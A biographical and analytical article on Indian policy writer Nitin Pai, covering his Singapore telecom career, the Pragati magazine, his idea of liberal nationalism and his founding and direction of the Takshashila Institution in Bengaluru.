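# Nitin Pai: from Singapore technology policy to the Takshashila Institution

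## Education and telecommunications work in Singapore

Nitin Pai is an Indian writer and teacher on public policy. He co-founded and directs the Takshashila Institution, an independent think tank and school of public policy in Bengaluru (Bangalore). Before moving back to Bengaluru to run it, he spent almost two decades in Singapore, where he studied engineering, worked as a telecommunications regulator, sold cable capacity and then returned to government policymaking.

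Most of the available information about those years comes from Pai himself. He gave his longest account to the podcaster Amit Varma, a friend from his blogging days, in *The Liberal Nationalism of Nitin Pai* (2023), an episode of The Seen and the Unseen. The short biographies that accompany his columns and talks mostly repeat one another. Independent records of the scholarship, the satellite project and the undersea cable are good enough to check his dates and, in one or two places, to show that a claim is overstated.

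### Degrees and a scholarship

Pai grew up in several Indian towns and returned to Bangalore, his birthplace, for two years of pre-university study at National College in the Jayanagar district. In 1993 he left for Singapore to study electrical engineering at Nanyang Technological University (NTU).

Singapore Airlines and the Singaporean shipping firm Neptune Orient Lines paid for Pai's scholarship. *25 years of SIA-NOL scholarship*, a 2018 Connected to India article by a later recipient, dates the scheme to 1993 and places Pai in its first batch, which supports his own account of when he started. The companies sent 20 scholars to Nanyang Technological University that year and 30 to the National University of Singapore. Selection was based on school results, an aptitude test and an interview, and almost everyone chosen in the 1990s had an average above 90%. The award covered tuition, accommodation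 and flights, and included a living allowance of S$6,000 a year.

In return, graduates had to work for six years for the sponsor or an organisation the sponsor chose, or failing that, for a company registered in Singapore. This bond partly explains why Pai began his career in Singapore. He told Varma that in his second week there he had announced that he would finish his degree, serve the bond and go home. A professor replied that everybody said that and few did it. A four-year degree beginning in 1993 would mean the bond ended in about 2003. Pai stayed years longer, though he says he never doubted that he would go back.

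When Pai arrived in Singapore, India had only just begun to dismantle its system of business licences. As he remembers it, Indian families in his childhood could wait 20 years for a telephone, and a shop sold a handful of soft drinks. A Singapore supermarket astonished him. He also noticed a limit to Singapore's openness, as it did not then allow satellite television, which had reached Indian homes a few years earlier.

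By his own account, Pai was an erratic student. He spent much of his time in the computer room, where he built text-based services on the university's network that he now compares to Facebook and Twitter. His grades were terrible until his final year, when they became very good, and he says he doesn't know why in either case. He told Varma that he still approaches public policy as an engineer, expecting a series of improvements on the status quo rather than an elegant solution.

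At NTU, Pai also played a small part in Singapore's entry into space. He has described himself as a member of the Merlion project team, which "eventually" put the country's first microsatellite into orbit. The word "eventually" matters because Merlion itself was radio equipment that flew on somebody else's satellite. *Merlion L & S Band System* (Chua, Phua and colleagues, 1999) describes it as a transponder, a device that receives a signal from the ground on one frequency and sends it back down on another. Its purpose was to test how well such links work from low orbit. A terminal on the ground needs far less power to reach a satellite 650 km up than one at the usual 36,000 km, which makes satellite telephones practical, but the lower satellite also moves quickly across the sky, so the signal strength changes.

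The Merlion payload from Nanyang Technological University (NTU) flew on UoSAT-12, a British satellite weighing more than 300 kg. Surrey Satellite Technology funded and developed the satellite and invited NTU to contribute a payload, according to eoPortal's *UoSAT-12*. It launched from Baikonur, Kazakhstan, on 21 April 1999 on a converted Soviet ballistic missile. The first microsatellite Singapore built itself was the 106 kg X-SAT, and NTU's *Milestones* dates its launch to 20 April 2011. NTU's *20th year of Singapore's space heritage* (2019) credits Merlion's success with paving the way for X-SAT.

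Pai's sentence is accurate if it allows for a gap of about fourteen years between his graduation and the microsatellite. His own part in the project is less clear. The project began in 1996 with a satellite tracking station on the NTU campus, while some of the university's engineers went to work in Surrey. Pai recalls having great fun setting up "the university satellite system", which sounds like the tracking station. On a normal four-year course he would have left in 1997, two years before the launch, and his name is not among the eight on the 1999 paper.

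Pai earned his other degree much later, a master's in public administration, with a gold medal, from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy at the National University of Singapore. His biographies don't give the year, but it was probably between 2004 and 2009. The school dates from 2004, according to stats.video's *Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy*. Pai told Varma that he had the idea of starting a policy school in India after studying the subject, and he remembers discussing Takshashila with people in 2009.

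Pai does not seem to have a doctorate. Neither his own account of his education nor *Nitin Pai*, his biography on the Takshashila Institution's site, lists anything above a master's degree. One contributor page at India's World, also titled *Nitin Pai*, calls him "Dr.", but another page there omits the title. The "Dr." looks like an editor's mistake.

### At the telecommunications regulator

Pai's first job after NTU was designing pagers and mobile phones. The manufacturer failed in the Asian financial crisis of 1997, and he began applying for every engineering job advertised in the newspapers. One of these applications led to a job at the Telecommunications Authority of Singapore, the government body that regulated the telephone companies. He named the agency in his conversation with Varma, while the short biographies mention only that he worked for the Singapore government. He gave no starting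 date, but the order of events suggests late 1997 or 1998.

The authority was trying to work out how to govern the internet. In Pai's telling, his interviewers knew telephones thoroughly but didn't understand the internet at all, and they spent both interviews learning from him. About half a dozen young recruits joined at the same time. He remembers attending a meeting of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, as Singapore's entire delegation at 21, and signing what was "probably legally a treaty" on behalf of the country's president. It seems more likely that a new recruit would be left to sign a technical agreement between regulators than a full treaty.

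When Pai joined the authority, Singapore Telecommunications (SingTel) still had the exclusive right to provide fixed-line and international telephone service. A second mobile operator had started up in 1997, and a few licensed firms were competing to sell internet access. On 1 April 2000 the government opened the whole market, allowing any company that met the licence conditions to build its own network or sell telephone and internet services over another company's.

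Pai worked at the regulator in the run-up to that date, so the chronology supports him. He has given two accounts of how much of the policy was his. He told Varma that his cohort wrote the liberalisation policies for telecoms and the internet "for the whole world", but elsewhere he calls his role in deregulation a small one. The second account is much easier to believe, because he was in his early twenties and in his first government job, at an agency carrying out a decision that ministers had to take. Retellings tend to omit that the role was small. For example, the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, introduced its interview with him, *Nitin Pai on Educating Citizens* (Rajagopalan and Pai, 2023), by saying that he "played a role" in deregulation and in the deployment of broadband.

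### SingTel and the cable to Chennai

Between two periods in government, Pai spent a couple of years at SingTel, which his former employer regulated. He handled sales of satellite and undersea cable capacity for the Middle East, India and Southeast Asia. Telephone companies and internet providers buy or lease this capacity to carry their customers' traffic abroad.

Pai has not published the dates of his job at SingTel, but a cable he remembers from the job allows a rough estimate. SingTel had invested in Bharti, an Indian telephone group, and the two companies were laying an undersea cable from Tuas, in western Singapore, to Chennai, on India's southeast coast. Construction started in late 2000, and Submarine Cable Map's *i2i Cable Network (i2icn)* gives April 2002 as the month the cable was ready for service. Pai must have been at SingTel for at least part of that time.

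*Bharti and SingTel celebrate completion of i2i cable network*, a trade report on the Indian Television Dot Com site, describes the project most fully. Bharti and SingTel each owned half of Network i2i, the joint venture that built the cable, which cost US$250 million. The 3,200 km cable was the first private one between India and Singapore. The companies called its design capacity of 8.4 terabits per second the largest in the world. It achieved this capacity by sending many wavelengths of light down each fibre at once, each carrying its own data.

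The companies also said that the cable could support 130 million dial-up internet connections at the same time. That is about 65 kilobits per second for each connection, slightly more than a dial-up modem could handle. The companies were building far ahead of demand, as Bharti's listed telephone company had about 1.55 million customers of all kinds at the end of February 2002. Cables of this sort normally open with only part of their capacity switched on, so the 130 million figure is best read as what the cable could eventually support.

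Pai says the cable "dramatically altered the internet landscape in India". He was selling capacity for one of its owners, so his assessment is not neutral, but there are good reasons to think the cable mattered. India opened its domestic and international long-distance markets to competition on 1 April 2002, the same month the cable entered service. Until then, VSNL had held a monopoly on international calls. A private operator now had both the legal right to carry calls abroad and its own high-capacity cable to carry them, and Bharti planned to use the cable to launch international dialling. SingTel and Bharti also promised other carriers access on non-exclusive terms. If they kept that promise, Bharti's competitors would have benefited too. The companies made their announcement before the cable carried any commercial traffic, so it cannot be used to measure how far the cable itself lowered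 prices or increased traffic.

Bharti Airtel, as the Indian company is now known, is the only listed owner of i2i. In July 2026, Verdict quoted Brendan Swan, an analyst at the research firm GlobalData, on a new investment by Tata Communications in the same route. Swan said the only other direct system between Chennai and Singapore was i2i, which was then 24 years old.

When Pai says "we built" the cable, he means SingTel. He worked in sales and does not claim to have engineered it. Because he knew both telecoms and India, SingTel wanted him in Delhi to work on its venture with Bharti. He told Varma that one of his bosses, while they were driving through the city, pointed to a bungalow in the grand colonial-era district and said he could live there. Pai privately doubted that any SingTel salary would cover it. He enjoyed the work but did not think it was what he wanted to do in India, so he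 returned to the Singapore government instead.

### The second period in government

The record is thinnest for this period, which was probably the longest of Pai's working life in Singapore. His biographies do not name the agency that took him back. The obvious candidate is the Infocomm Development Authority, which had replaced his old employer at the end of 1999. *ICT, The Strategic Enabler Towards A Knowledge Based Society* (Umar, 2012), a presentation by one of the authority's directors, described it as the single agency responsible for planning, policy, regulation and industry development in information and communications technology. That remit would cover nearly everything Pai says he did, but this is still a guess, and the Singapore government had other bodies that worked on technology.

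The subjects Pai worked on in Singapore are a little clearer than his employer. *Nitin Pai*, a biography from the Centre for Civil Society (CCS), a think tank in Delhi, lists deregulation, broadband infrastructure and "strategic technology foresight". In government, foresight usually means studying which technologies are coming and what the state should do about them before they arrive. Of the three subjects, it sounds most like Pai's later writing, but it is also the least detailed.

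Singapore's public broadband programme ran for many years, and Pai could have worked on it in either of his government periods. In the late 1990s the state backed an early nationwide network called Singapore ONE. Later, under a ten-year plan named Intelligent Nation 2015, it offered up to S$1 billion in grants for a fibre network to reach homes and offices across the island. The grants required one company to lay and own the fibre, another to run the electronics that carried data over it, and both to sell access to retail providers on equal terms, so that no single firm could own the line into a house and keep its rivals off it. This went further than the licensing of competitors in 2000, because a licensed company still needed a way to reach customers. Pai claims only a small part in the deployment of broadband, and his biographies do not link him to a particular network or decision.

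Takshashila's biography says Pai spent "more than a decade" in government service in total. This fits if he moved back to India in 2012, the year that both he and Business Standard's *Nitin Pai* give. He began in 1997 or 1998 and spent about two years at SingTel, which leaves twelve or thirteen years in government, less any time he took off for his master's. However, *Nitin Pai featured in a piece, on starting Takshashila*, a newspaper profile reproduced by the Takshashila Institution, has him back in Bangalore by 2009, which would make "more than a decade" hard to reach.

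Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the Indian software company Infosys, nominated Pai for a list of intellectuals in the online newspaper The Print. Takshashila Institution's *Takshashila's Nitin Pai is Featured on The Print's List of Intellectuals* quotes the citation, in which Nilekani praised Pai for "giving up a comfortable job" in Singapore. Nilekani said the job involved strategic technology, broadband infrastructure and deregulation. The Centre for Civil Society's biography lists the same three items, so he may have been working from Pai's own summary. Pai began writing a public policy blog, The Acorn, in 2003, before he gave up the job.

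## The Acorn, Pragati and the idea of India's national interest

By the time Pai started The Acorn, he was working for a government and doubted much of what governments do. He had begun reading about policy in the library of Singapore's telecommunications authority, where few of his colleagues went and where he discovered The Economist. Within a couple of years he was reading it cover to cover, and he told The Seen and the Unseen that it was like a very opinionated friend. About five years into government service, he had become a critic of intervention in markets, though his job required it. He made himself very unpopular at a staff conference by asking his colleagues whether the figures for growth and innovation would really fall if the whole organisation took a year's holiday on full pay.

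His interest in foreign affairs began earlier. At school and college he took the National Cadet Corps, India's military youth organisation, seriously. When satellite television arrived around 1991, he was shocked to see a map of India on the BBC or CNN that included only the part of Kashmir that India controlled. The maps he had grown up with showed all of Kashmir as Indian. He was angry with the broadcasters at first, and then tried to find out why their map was different.

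### A community of bloggers

*The Acorn* became a long-running record of Pai's views on these subjects. By April 2025 its index ran to 177 pages, with 23 posts on the first, which suggests about 4,000 posts in all. He now adds only two or three a month, so he must have posted far more often in earlier years.

Other Indians were writing similar blogs, and some joined Pai in a group called Indian National Interest. According to Takshashila's own timeline, they wanted a place for serious discussion of foreign affairs and public policy. They had day jobs, and many wrote under pseudonyms.

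They thought India lacked a reputable national publication with a global outlook. Pai saw a broader problem. Around 2005, it struck him that India resembled the United States of 1905, with fast growth, new fortunes, a great deal of corruption and an elite that paid little attention to the rest of the world. By his account, Americans spent the next few decades building institutions such as the New York Public Library and the Council on Foreign Relations, and working out what their country stood for. India, he thought, had many of the same conditions but no such "intellectual establishment". The comparison is loose, and Pai grants that wars also contributed a lot to America's rise.

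When people asked in 2008 why the Reserve Bank of India had done well, the usual answer was that its governor, Y. V. Reddy, was a great man. Pai agreed about Reddy, but he wanted to know the reasoning behind the decisions and complained that nobody had written it down.

### Pragati, from PDF to podcast

The group launched Pragati, which means "progress" in Hindi, at the start of April 2007. *Indian National Interest Launch Print Magazine* (2007), a blog post welcoming the launch, called the group a "consortium of blogs" and singled out The Acorn for praise. Despite that headline, the magazine was at first a PDF laid out for printing. The economist Atanu Dey announced the first issue on his blog in *Pragati* (2007) and told readers to print it and give copies to friends. A print edition followed in about 2010, and the free download continued.

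Pragati's *Issue 26* (2009) led with a controversy in China over a book that called for a more nationalist foreign policy. The editors thought Indians had largely missed the debate, and they were as interested in other Chinese thinkers' responses as in the book itself. The same issue covered relations between the Communist Party and the army.

Pragati's *Issue 37* (2010) covered a wider range of subjects. Rasik Ravindra wrote the cover feature on India's polar research, Michael Spacek argued that better government was the way to defeat the Maoist insurgency, and Barun Mitra attacked a bill to reserve parliamentary seats for women. Abbas Daiyar, writing from an Afghan perspective, wanted India to do more in Afghanistan. The editors introduced Richard Gowan's piece on United Nations peacekeeping as a counter-argument to their own view. The magazine was open to outsiders and to disagreement,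 although its own circle wrote a good part of it. V. Anantha Nageswaran and Mukul Asher, who both contributed to Issue 37, are listed on the advisory panel in a later issue, which Pai edited with Ravikiran Rao, Sushant K. Singh and Dhruva Jaishankar.

By then, members of the community had founded the Takshashila Institution, which took over as Pragati's publisher in May 2010. The editors explained in *Issue 38* (2010) that they wanted a stronger institutional basis for the magazine.

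Pai relaunched Pragati in 2017 with Amit Varma as editor, and related podcasts soon followed. In 2019 Takshashila converted Pragati itself to audio and started a daily podcast, All Things Policy, which later absorbed Pragati. In its timeline, Takshashila describes Pragati as "recast" that year. Varma, who had edited it for a couple of years, calls this a shutdown, which is more accurate from a reader's point of view.

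### What Pai means by the national interest

Pragati's first editorial described India as a land of "over a billion minorities" and said that both its rulers and its adversaries had exploited its differences of religion, language, ethnicity and wealth. It defined the national interest as defeating this policy of divide and rule by upholding individual rights and removing barriers to equal opportunity. The editors also cared about the strength of the state, but for a moral reason, because they believed the republic offered its citizens their best hope of a good life.

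Wikipedia's article on *Pragati* quotes a fuller version of the argument, which it credits to the group's writers in general. In this version, people need a state to enjoy their rights in practice, so they give up some freedom to it, and in return it secures their remaining freedoms and their well-being. The state's survival therefore matters to every citizen, and India should protect its own survival by maximising its power relative to other countries. Pai has made the central step of this argument himself, telling the Centre for Internet & Society that most republics take away part of your liberty to guarantee the rest, and that he expected cyberspace to be no different.

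This reasoning has a gap because "national interest" first means the survival and security of the state, and then "the well-being and development of all its citizens". The two often go together, but a state can become more secure while many of its citizens become worse off. Going from survival to maximum relative power is also a large step, since many small states survive without seeking such power.

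Defining the national interest as the well-being of all citizens lets Pai separate it from the interests of whoever claims to speak for the nation. Under this definition, a government can act against the national interest. In *Patriotism without nationalism* (2016), a column for The Hindu, Pai criticised the mindset of Narendra Modi's government and the partisanship of the police.

The national interest does not belong to a party either. In 2011 Pai wrote a post on The Acorn against the anti-corruption campaigner Anna Hazare, who was on hunger strike to demand a powerful ombudsman. Pai thought a hunger strike was about the least democratic way to change a law. He remembers receiving some 2,000 hostile messages in one weekend, some suggesting that Sonia Gandhi, the leader of the ruling Congress party, was paying him, and others that he belonged to the rival BJP.

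Pai distinguishes Indian nationalism from Hindutva, the ideology of Hindu nationalism, most sharply in ThePrint's *One thing India can teach the West is this*. He warns there that a nationalism that requires one language and one religion could tear the country apart.

### Liberal nationalism

Pai calls his politics liberal nationalism, the general theme of his column in The Hindu in 2015 and 2016. He argues that liberty needs a state to protect it, and that the state needs power. He also argues that the leaders of India's independence movement, from Dadabhai Naoroji to Gandhi, Nehru and Patel, all needed to unite people of many castes and religions in one nation. They wanted self-rule and did not act out of hatred for the British. The constitution then promised justice, liberty, equality and fraternity to every citizen. Since this nationalism never required people to share a language, race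 or religion, Indians can strengthen the nation without forcing anyone to conform. Pai concludes that they should "insist on both" liberalism and nationalism.

Pai admits that some in the movement hated the British and took up arms, that the Muslim League and the Hindu Mahasabha rejected the idea of a plural nation, and that the republic has often fallen short of its constitution. Research from the Carnegie Endowment (2019) broadly supports his reading of the founding. It describes India as a "state-nation", in which people could belong to the nation and also take pride in being Tamil, Hindu or Yadav (a caste group). But that model also recognised groups and gave some states special terms, so it centred less on the individual than Pai's version.

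In 2023 Pai told Varma that India was an "us-less nation". He said Indians have married within small communities for some 1,600 years, and have a strong sense of "us" within each community but a weak one across them. He remembered playing as a child with rich and poor, Hindus and Muslims, on open grounds of a kind now often fenced off. He thinks "we the people" still has to be constructed. This is hard to reconcile with his claim in ThePrint that Indian nationalism already works on the scale of a subcontinent, unless people can feel loyal to a nation without much trusting their fellow citizens, which may well be his view.

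In Newslaundry's *Nitin Pai on liberal nationalism*, published in July 2020, Pai said that liberal nationalism can exist only in India, because people elsewhere will argue that nobody can be both liberal and nationalist. He also thought Indian nationalism could work globally because "it does not insist on a single language, race and religion".

"Only" is too strong, because Giuseppe Mazzini campaigned for both Italian unity and individual rights in the nineteenth century, and Switzerland manages with four national languages. Pai's column in ThePrint also counts against it, since there would be little use in India teaching the West something only India could do. It is easier to defend Pai's more modest observation that Europe has German, Italian and Dutch nationalists but no European ones, whereas India has built a single national identity across a comparable range of peoples. In *The Acorn*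 in October 2023, Pai extended the idea beyond India, arguing that the world needed a better organising principle than national self-determination.

### Student slogans and covert killing

Pai's February 2016 column in The Hindu concerned students at Jawaharlal Nehru University in Delhi who had allegedly chanted anti-India slogans, and the violence that followed. At the city's Patiala House courts, lawyers and a local politician resorted to violence in the name of nationalism, and the police refused to intervene when journalists were attacked. Pai defended the students' right to shout such slogans as long as there was no violence, arguing that the slogans had offended people's sentiments but had not harmed their security. The attack on the journalists illustrated his view that people have no liberty in practice without a state willing to protect them, and that nationalism without liberalism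 is "a monster".

That was a fairly easy case for him because he did not think security was at stake. A harder one came in September 2023, when Canada's government alleged that Indian officials were involved in the killing of Hardeep Singh Nijjar, a Sikh separatist and Canadian citizen. In Mint's *Covert action is a troublesome but often useful tool of statecraft*, Pai wrote that there was too little public information to assess the allegation. But he rejected the idea that democracies don't carry out targeted killings. He argued that every sovereign state has covert action available to it, and cited the journalist Ronen Bergman's history of Israeli operations, which records more than 1,000 deaths by the turn of the century and 800 operations since.

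Other Indian commentators made similar points more forcefully. The strategic analyst Brahma Chellaney, for example, called America "the Big Daddy of extraterritorial assassinations" (quoted in The Intercept, 2023).

This answers Western critics who claim their own countries are innocent, but it does much less to show that targeted killing is compatible with liberalism. Democracies have also tortured prisoners, and few people conclude that torture is liberal. A commentary in ThePrint goes through American, Israeli and Russian killings and still holds that the lack of an agreed norm is no reason to ignore the arguments against covert action. *Liberal Democratic Killing*, a book review in La Vie des idées, identifies risks to the rule of law, open debate and the separation of powers.

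Pai's definition of the national interest doesn't settle the matter either. It makes the Indian state responsible for the rights of Indian citizens, and Nijjar was not one. If killing him made Indians safer, the definition would seem to permit it. But a liberal who believes that rights belong to all individuals, not only citizens, has to object to killing anyone without trial. Secrecy is also a problem, because citizens who don't know about an operation can't tell whether it served the nation or only the government of the day.

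### The case against joining the two

Philosophers discuss a general version of this problem. Nationalism in its most typical form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, places the nation's claims above any other claim on a person's allegiance, while liberals hold that some individual rights come first. When the two conflict, one has to give way, and "insist on both" is no help in deciding which.

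Pai answers by pointing to India's existence. He writes that if theorists call liberal nationalism a contradiction in terms, they should update their theories. In the Hindu column he compares Indians to the bumblebee, which keeps flying although scientists supposedly proved that it can't. India's example shows that people can hold both loyalties, and they probably can most of the time. But the objection is about the times when they can't, and Pai says little about those beyond his view that Indians manage such tensions "reasonably well".

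Rabindranath Tagore's objection, which Pai quotes at length, goes deeper. Tagore defined the nation as a whole people organised for power. He feared that the effort to be strong would use up the energy people needed for moral ends, and that they would hand their consciences over to the machine they had built. People who were otherwise just could then do cruel things and feel proud of having done their duty. This objection applies directly to Pai's claim that India should maximise its power, and covert killing is a good example of what Tagore feared.

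Pai learns from Tagore that someone can love India and oppose nationalism, and he shares Tagore's dislike of treating the nation as an idol. He ends the column by saying that "we can be patriotic without being nationalists", which is an odd conclusion for a liberal nationalist. He does not answer the charge about conscience.

The argument has since become more pressing in India. *Nationalism is a Dishonourable Social Construct* (John, 2025) recounts a newspaper debate in which the political activist Yogendra Yadav argued that a harsher nationalism had, within a decade, overwhelmed the inclusive nationalism of the freedom movement. The newer kind puts the national interest above individual freedom and treats the government as if it were the nation. Yadav also blamed the secular elite for this change, accusing it of rootless cosmopolitanism. Pai takes a similar position in ThePrint. He sees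 no reason for Indians to stop calling themselves nationalists because of what the word came to mean in Europe, and he wants them to try harder where the republic falls short of its ideals.

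## Founding and directing the Takshashila Institution

The plan for an Indian policy school began at a 2008 lunch at the Lee Kuan Yew School in Singapore. According to Takshashila's timeline, Pai, Anand Sampath and a colleague named Srinivasan agreed that India needed somewhere to train students in public policy and civic leadership. They named the school after ancient Takshashila, or Taxila, a centre of learning some 2,500 years ago.

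In *Year Zero*, a report published on 31 December 2010, Pai (2010) wrote that he wanted to build "one of the best schools of statecraft in India". The founders began with a think tank, however, because most of them were still young and they needed to earn some credibility first. They also wanted to learn how the country worked before teaching anyone about it.

A "networked" think tank was a cheap way to do both. Its fellows lived in several countries, kept their day jobs and worked together over the internet. Pai expected to have more than a dozen fellows by January 2011. He admitted that Takshashila couldn't afford to hire people and put them in one building, but wrote that it would keep the networked model even if it could. But since 2018 Takshashila has had an office on Church Street in central Bengaluru, with its own analysts and programme managers, though many of its fellows are still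 part-time associates.

Takshashila counts seven co-founders: Pai, Sampath, Narayan Ramachandran, Sameer Wagle, Mukul Asher, V. Anantha Nageswaran and Niranjan Rajadhyaksha. Aruna Urs was the first employee. In October 2009 the philanthropist Rohini Nilekani made a grant that, in Pai's words, let the founders start "much faster than we otherwise could".

### The disputed dates

Takshashila's timeline dates its founding to mid-2009, but its *Policy School* page gives 2010, as does the charity directory Give.do in *The Takshashila Institution*. Both dates are defensible. By December 2009 the group was active enough to run a one-day course for senior defence officials with the National Maritime Foundation, a think tank in Delhi.

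People began working together as Takshashila in 2009, and the group probably became a charitable trust in 2010. In *Where there is no party line*, a July post on The Acorn, Pai (2015) wrote that almost five years had passed since a registrar's office in Chennai stamped the first papers, which points to the second half of 2010. By then the group had already taken over Pragati, its magazine.

Pai and Business Standard date his return to India to 2012, which is more convincing than the 2009 given in a 2013 Bangalore Mirror profile that Takshashila reproduces. The newspaper seems to have merged his return with the institution's founding. Takshashila also chose Bengaluru for its headquarters in 2012, after seriously considering Goa, and opened its first office there in a house in a quiet residential neighbourhood.

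Pai began working full-time on Takshashila before he moved countries. He wrote in *Year Zero* that he had done so since August 2010, thanks to a friend's personal sponsorship. If he left the Singapore government then, he had worked there for ten or eleven years, not twelve or thirteen.

### Why teaching became central

Pai's case for a school rests on what he calls the governance gap. India's economy had grown and changed quickly since the 1990s, and he thought its government had not kept up. Every sector, from telecoms to agriculture, needed officials with both specialist knowledge and management skills, and government agencies had too few of them.

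He also thinks citizens need educating. He told Rajagopalan that officials who want to do good often face voters who ask them for the wrong things. He compared this to old stories in which a god offers a man a boon after twelve years of penance, and the man asks for something that ruins him.

In Singapore, Pai used to argue with Nageswaran about charity. Nageswaran gave generously, but Pai objected that a charity feeding a city's children made it easier for the state to neglect its duty to feed them. He told The Seen and the Unseen that he is now more sympathetic to giving, because reforming a system can take too long to help anyone who is hungry today. But he still thinks well-off Indians should work on the system, which he does by training others to do so.

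Another, practical reason was that few Indian universities taught public policy, so think tanks struggled to find researchers. In an interview with Annapoorna Ravichander of On Think Tanks, a group that studies such organisations, Pai said the real shortage was of talent, not money.

In late 2011, Pai and his colleagues announced the Graduate Certificate in Public Policy (GCPP), which was meant to fit a full policy programme into twelve weeks. Only a year earlier, Pai had written that he did not want to start the school "tomorrow morning". The first 25 students, including co-founder Wagle, began in January 2012. Several others later worked with Takshashila, so the institution drew recruits from the course from its first intake.

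### How the course works

Takshashila has taught the GCPP online from the start, which was unusual in 2012. Students now choose one of three versions, which the Takshashila Institution's *Graduate Certificate in Public Policy* page lists as advanced public policy, technology and policy, and defence and foreign affairs. Classes run on Saturdays from 9:30 to 15:30. All students spend five weeks on policy analysis, economic reasoning and communication, then seven on their specialisation. Takshashila tells applicants to expect seven to ten hours of work a week.

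Students also meet for three days near Bengaluru to work through a simulated policy problem. Past groups have worked on semiconductor strategy and the governance of artificial intelligence. An earlier exercise was Nagara, a game about governing that Takshashila developed in 2014.

Takshashila Institution's *Technology and Policy* page lists a fee of ₹42,000 plus 18% tax, or ₹49,560 in total, for the cohort that ran from September to November 2026. Takshashila offers financial help, and more than a hundred serving members of the armed forces take the defence course free in each cohort. The next cohort, due to start in January 2027, is the 46th, which matches a rate of three a year since January 2012.

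In *Changing the 'India Story'*, an article in The Telegraph of India, Balakrishnan (2024) put the number of graduates at around 1,000 a year. If that is right and the soldiers finish the course, roughly three in ten graduates are military personnel who paid nothing.

The totals for alumni are harder to reconcile. Takshashila claimed more than 4,000 in 2021. In 2023 Amit Varma, introducing Pai on his podcast, said the school had taught over 10,000 people, and Takshashila's website still lists "10,000+" in late 2026. At a thousand new alumni a year, the total would now be about 9,000 based on the 2021 figure, or 13,000 based on the 2023 one. The 10,000 figure may include people who took shorter courses.

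Pai told Balakrishnan that Takshashila was "India's largest school of public policy by numbers". It may well be, but most of its students seem to come from a part-time certificate course that takes about 85 to 120 hours. Takshashila also runs a 48-week postgraduate programme, which began in 2017, and it helped Mount Carmel College in Bengaluru set up a two-year master's degree.

### Pai's work as director

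Pai says on his website that his job is mostly to make sure the coffee is as good as the research. When Ravichander asked him what he had learned as director, he replied, "if you want to think, don't start a think tank." He said people grossly underestimate how much time goes into management and fundraising.

He teaches international relations and public policy on the graduate programmes. He also has a fairly loose say in what Takshashila studies. By his account, the institution picks a few broad areas, lets its researchers follow their interests, and puts more money into whatever looks promising. It prefers questions that will matter in three to five years.

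Pai now shares the management of the Takshashila Institution with Pranay Kotasthane, the deputy director, Sowmya Prabhakar, the chief operating officer, and Malathi Renati, the head of the policy school, according to its *Team Takshashila* page. The page still lists Pai as co-founder and director, and Business Standard described him the same way in June 2026. His official Takshashila biography also gives these titles but is less reliable on current posts, as it still places him on a Karnataka government group on higher education that he left in 2022.

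### Indian money only

Takshashila's founders decided at the outset to accept no foreign donations. Pai gave two reasons in a 2015 post. He thought it would be ironic for foreigners to pay for an institution meant to build "the intellectual foundations of an India with global interests". He also expected opponents to use foreign grants to discredit its arguments. Takshashila had proposed letting foreign companies own 100% of defence manufacturers in India, and he asked readers to imagine making that case while holding a grant from a foreign foundation, even an unrelated one.

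The rule has cost Takshashila a good deal. Pai told ThePrint, in comments that Takshashila reproduces, that Indian philanthropists mostly prefer social work and activism, which have more tangible results than research. Small think tanks therefore close or compromise by taking up popular causes.

But if Takshashila has kept to its rule, it also has no foreign-funding licence for the government to cancel. The Centre for Policy Research (CPR), a prominent think tank in Delhi, lost its licence in January 2024, for reasons that CPR's *Statement* (2024) called "incomprehensible and disproportionate". However, the action against CPR followed a tax inspection in 2022, and an institution with only Indian donors can also face a tax inspection.

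Indian donors can also have interests of their own. By 2015 Rohini Nilekani was Takshashila's biggest donor. Pai wrote that she and the other donors had never hinted at what positions it should take, and that the people who pressed him hardest had given nothing. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but a donor doesn't have to hint, because anyone running a small institution knows whose money it can't do without. Takshashila concedes as much on its *Pay It Forward* page, which tells alumni that its independence depends on a broad and diversified base of supporters and asks them to give every year for five years.

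In ThePrint's *This is the next generation of Indian intellectuals*, from about 2018, Nandan Nilekani nominated Pai as a leading intellectual and praised him for "training a whole generation of policy professionals". India CSR, which covers corporate philanthropy, identifies Nandan as the husband of Rohini Nilekani, who funded Takshashila. ThePrint didn't mention this connection beside the nomination. His praise is not independent evidence of Takshashila's success, though he may simply admire what his wife chose to fund.

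Nandan Nilekani also led the creation of Aadhaar, India's national identity system, and technology policy is one of Takshashila's main subjects. How freely its researchers have criticised Aadhaar would be a much better test of its independence than the absence of donor instructions.

### Partners and paying customers

Takshashila's ban on foreign donations does not cover foreign partners. In 2014 it held a two-day conference in Bengaluru with the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, on India's economic growth and what it meant for the world. In 2020 the two organizations ran six online discussions called the China Challenge Series. These events complied with the rule as long as Hudson gave Takshashila no money. But Pai wanted the rule because opponents would otherwise accuse him of serving a foreign agenda, and joint events on China with an American think tank make that accusation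 almost as easy to make as foreign donations would.

Teaching companies raises a different problem, because they can pay for courses. Takshashila taught its first executive programme in 2014, to corporate communications staff from the Tata Group, and a year later launched one for executives in "strategic government engagement". *Executive Programme Proposal*, on the personal site of Takshashila's programme development manager, Carl Jaison, describes the appeal more directly, promising executives influence that "protects — and expands — their licence to operate". It is unclear whether Takshashila adopted this wording.

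The fees Takshashila earns by teaching companies how policy is made leave it less dependent on its donors. This teaching is not lobbying, but it gives the think tank a reason not to annoy the companies that pay for it. Its 2022 agreement to work with the Indian Space Association, an industry body, on space research and policy creates a similar incentive. Researchers who recommend opening a sector to private firms need to be especially careful about partnerships with those firms.

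### No party line

Takshashila has no official opinion that its members must follow. Pai believes that a think tank or a school can work well only if its people are free to disagree. He found this harder to manage than an organisation with a single view, since he has to mediate between colleagues and then explain to outsiders that neither side speaks for Takshashila. Because readers confuse his own views with the institution's, he also sometimes holds back and writes blander columns.

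This freedom has limits, since Takshashila openly favours what Pai calls liberal nationalism and its code of conduct requires members to "put India's national interest first". People who share those aims can disagree about a great deal, but a pacifist or a committed socialist would probably be uncomfortable there.

Pai accepts that Takshashila isn't neutral but denies that it is partisan. In 2015 he wrote that online supporters of the BJP had accused Takshashila of being on the Congress party's payroll, while Congress supporters called it a front for the RSS, the Hindu nationalist organisation from which the BJP grew. Followers of the anti-corruption campaigners Hazare and Arvind Kejriwal concluded that it favoured corruption. The Communists "somehow forgot to attack us", which he took as a sign of their irrelevance or his own.

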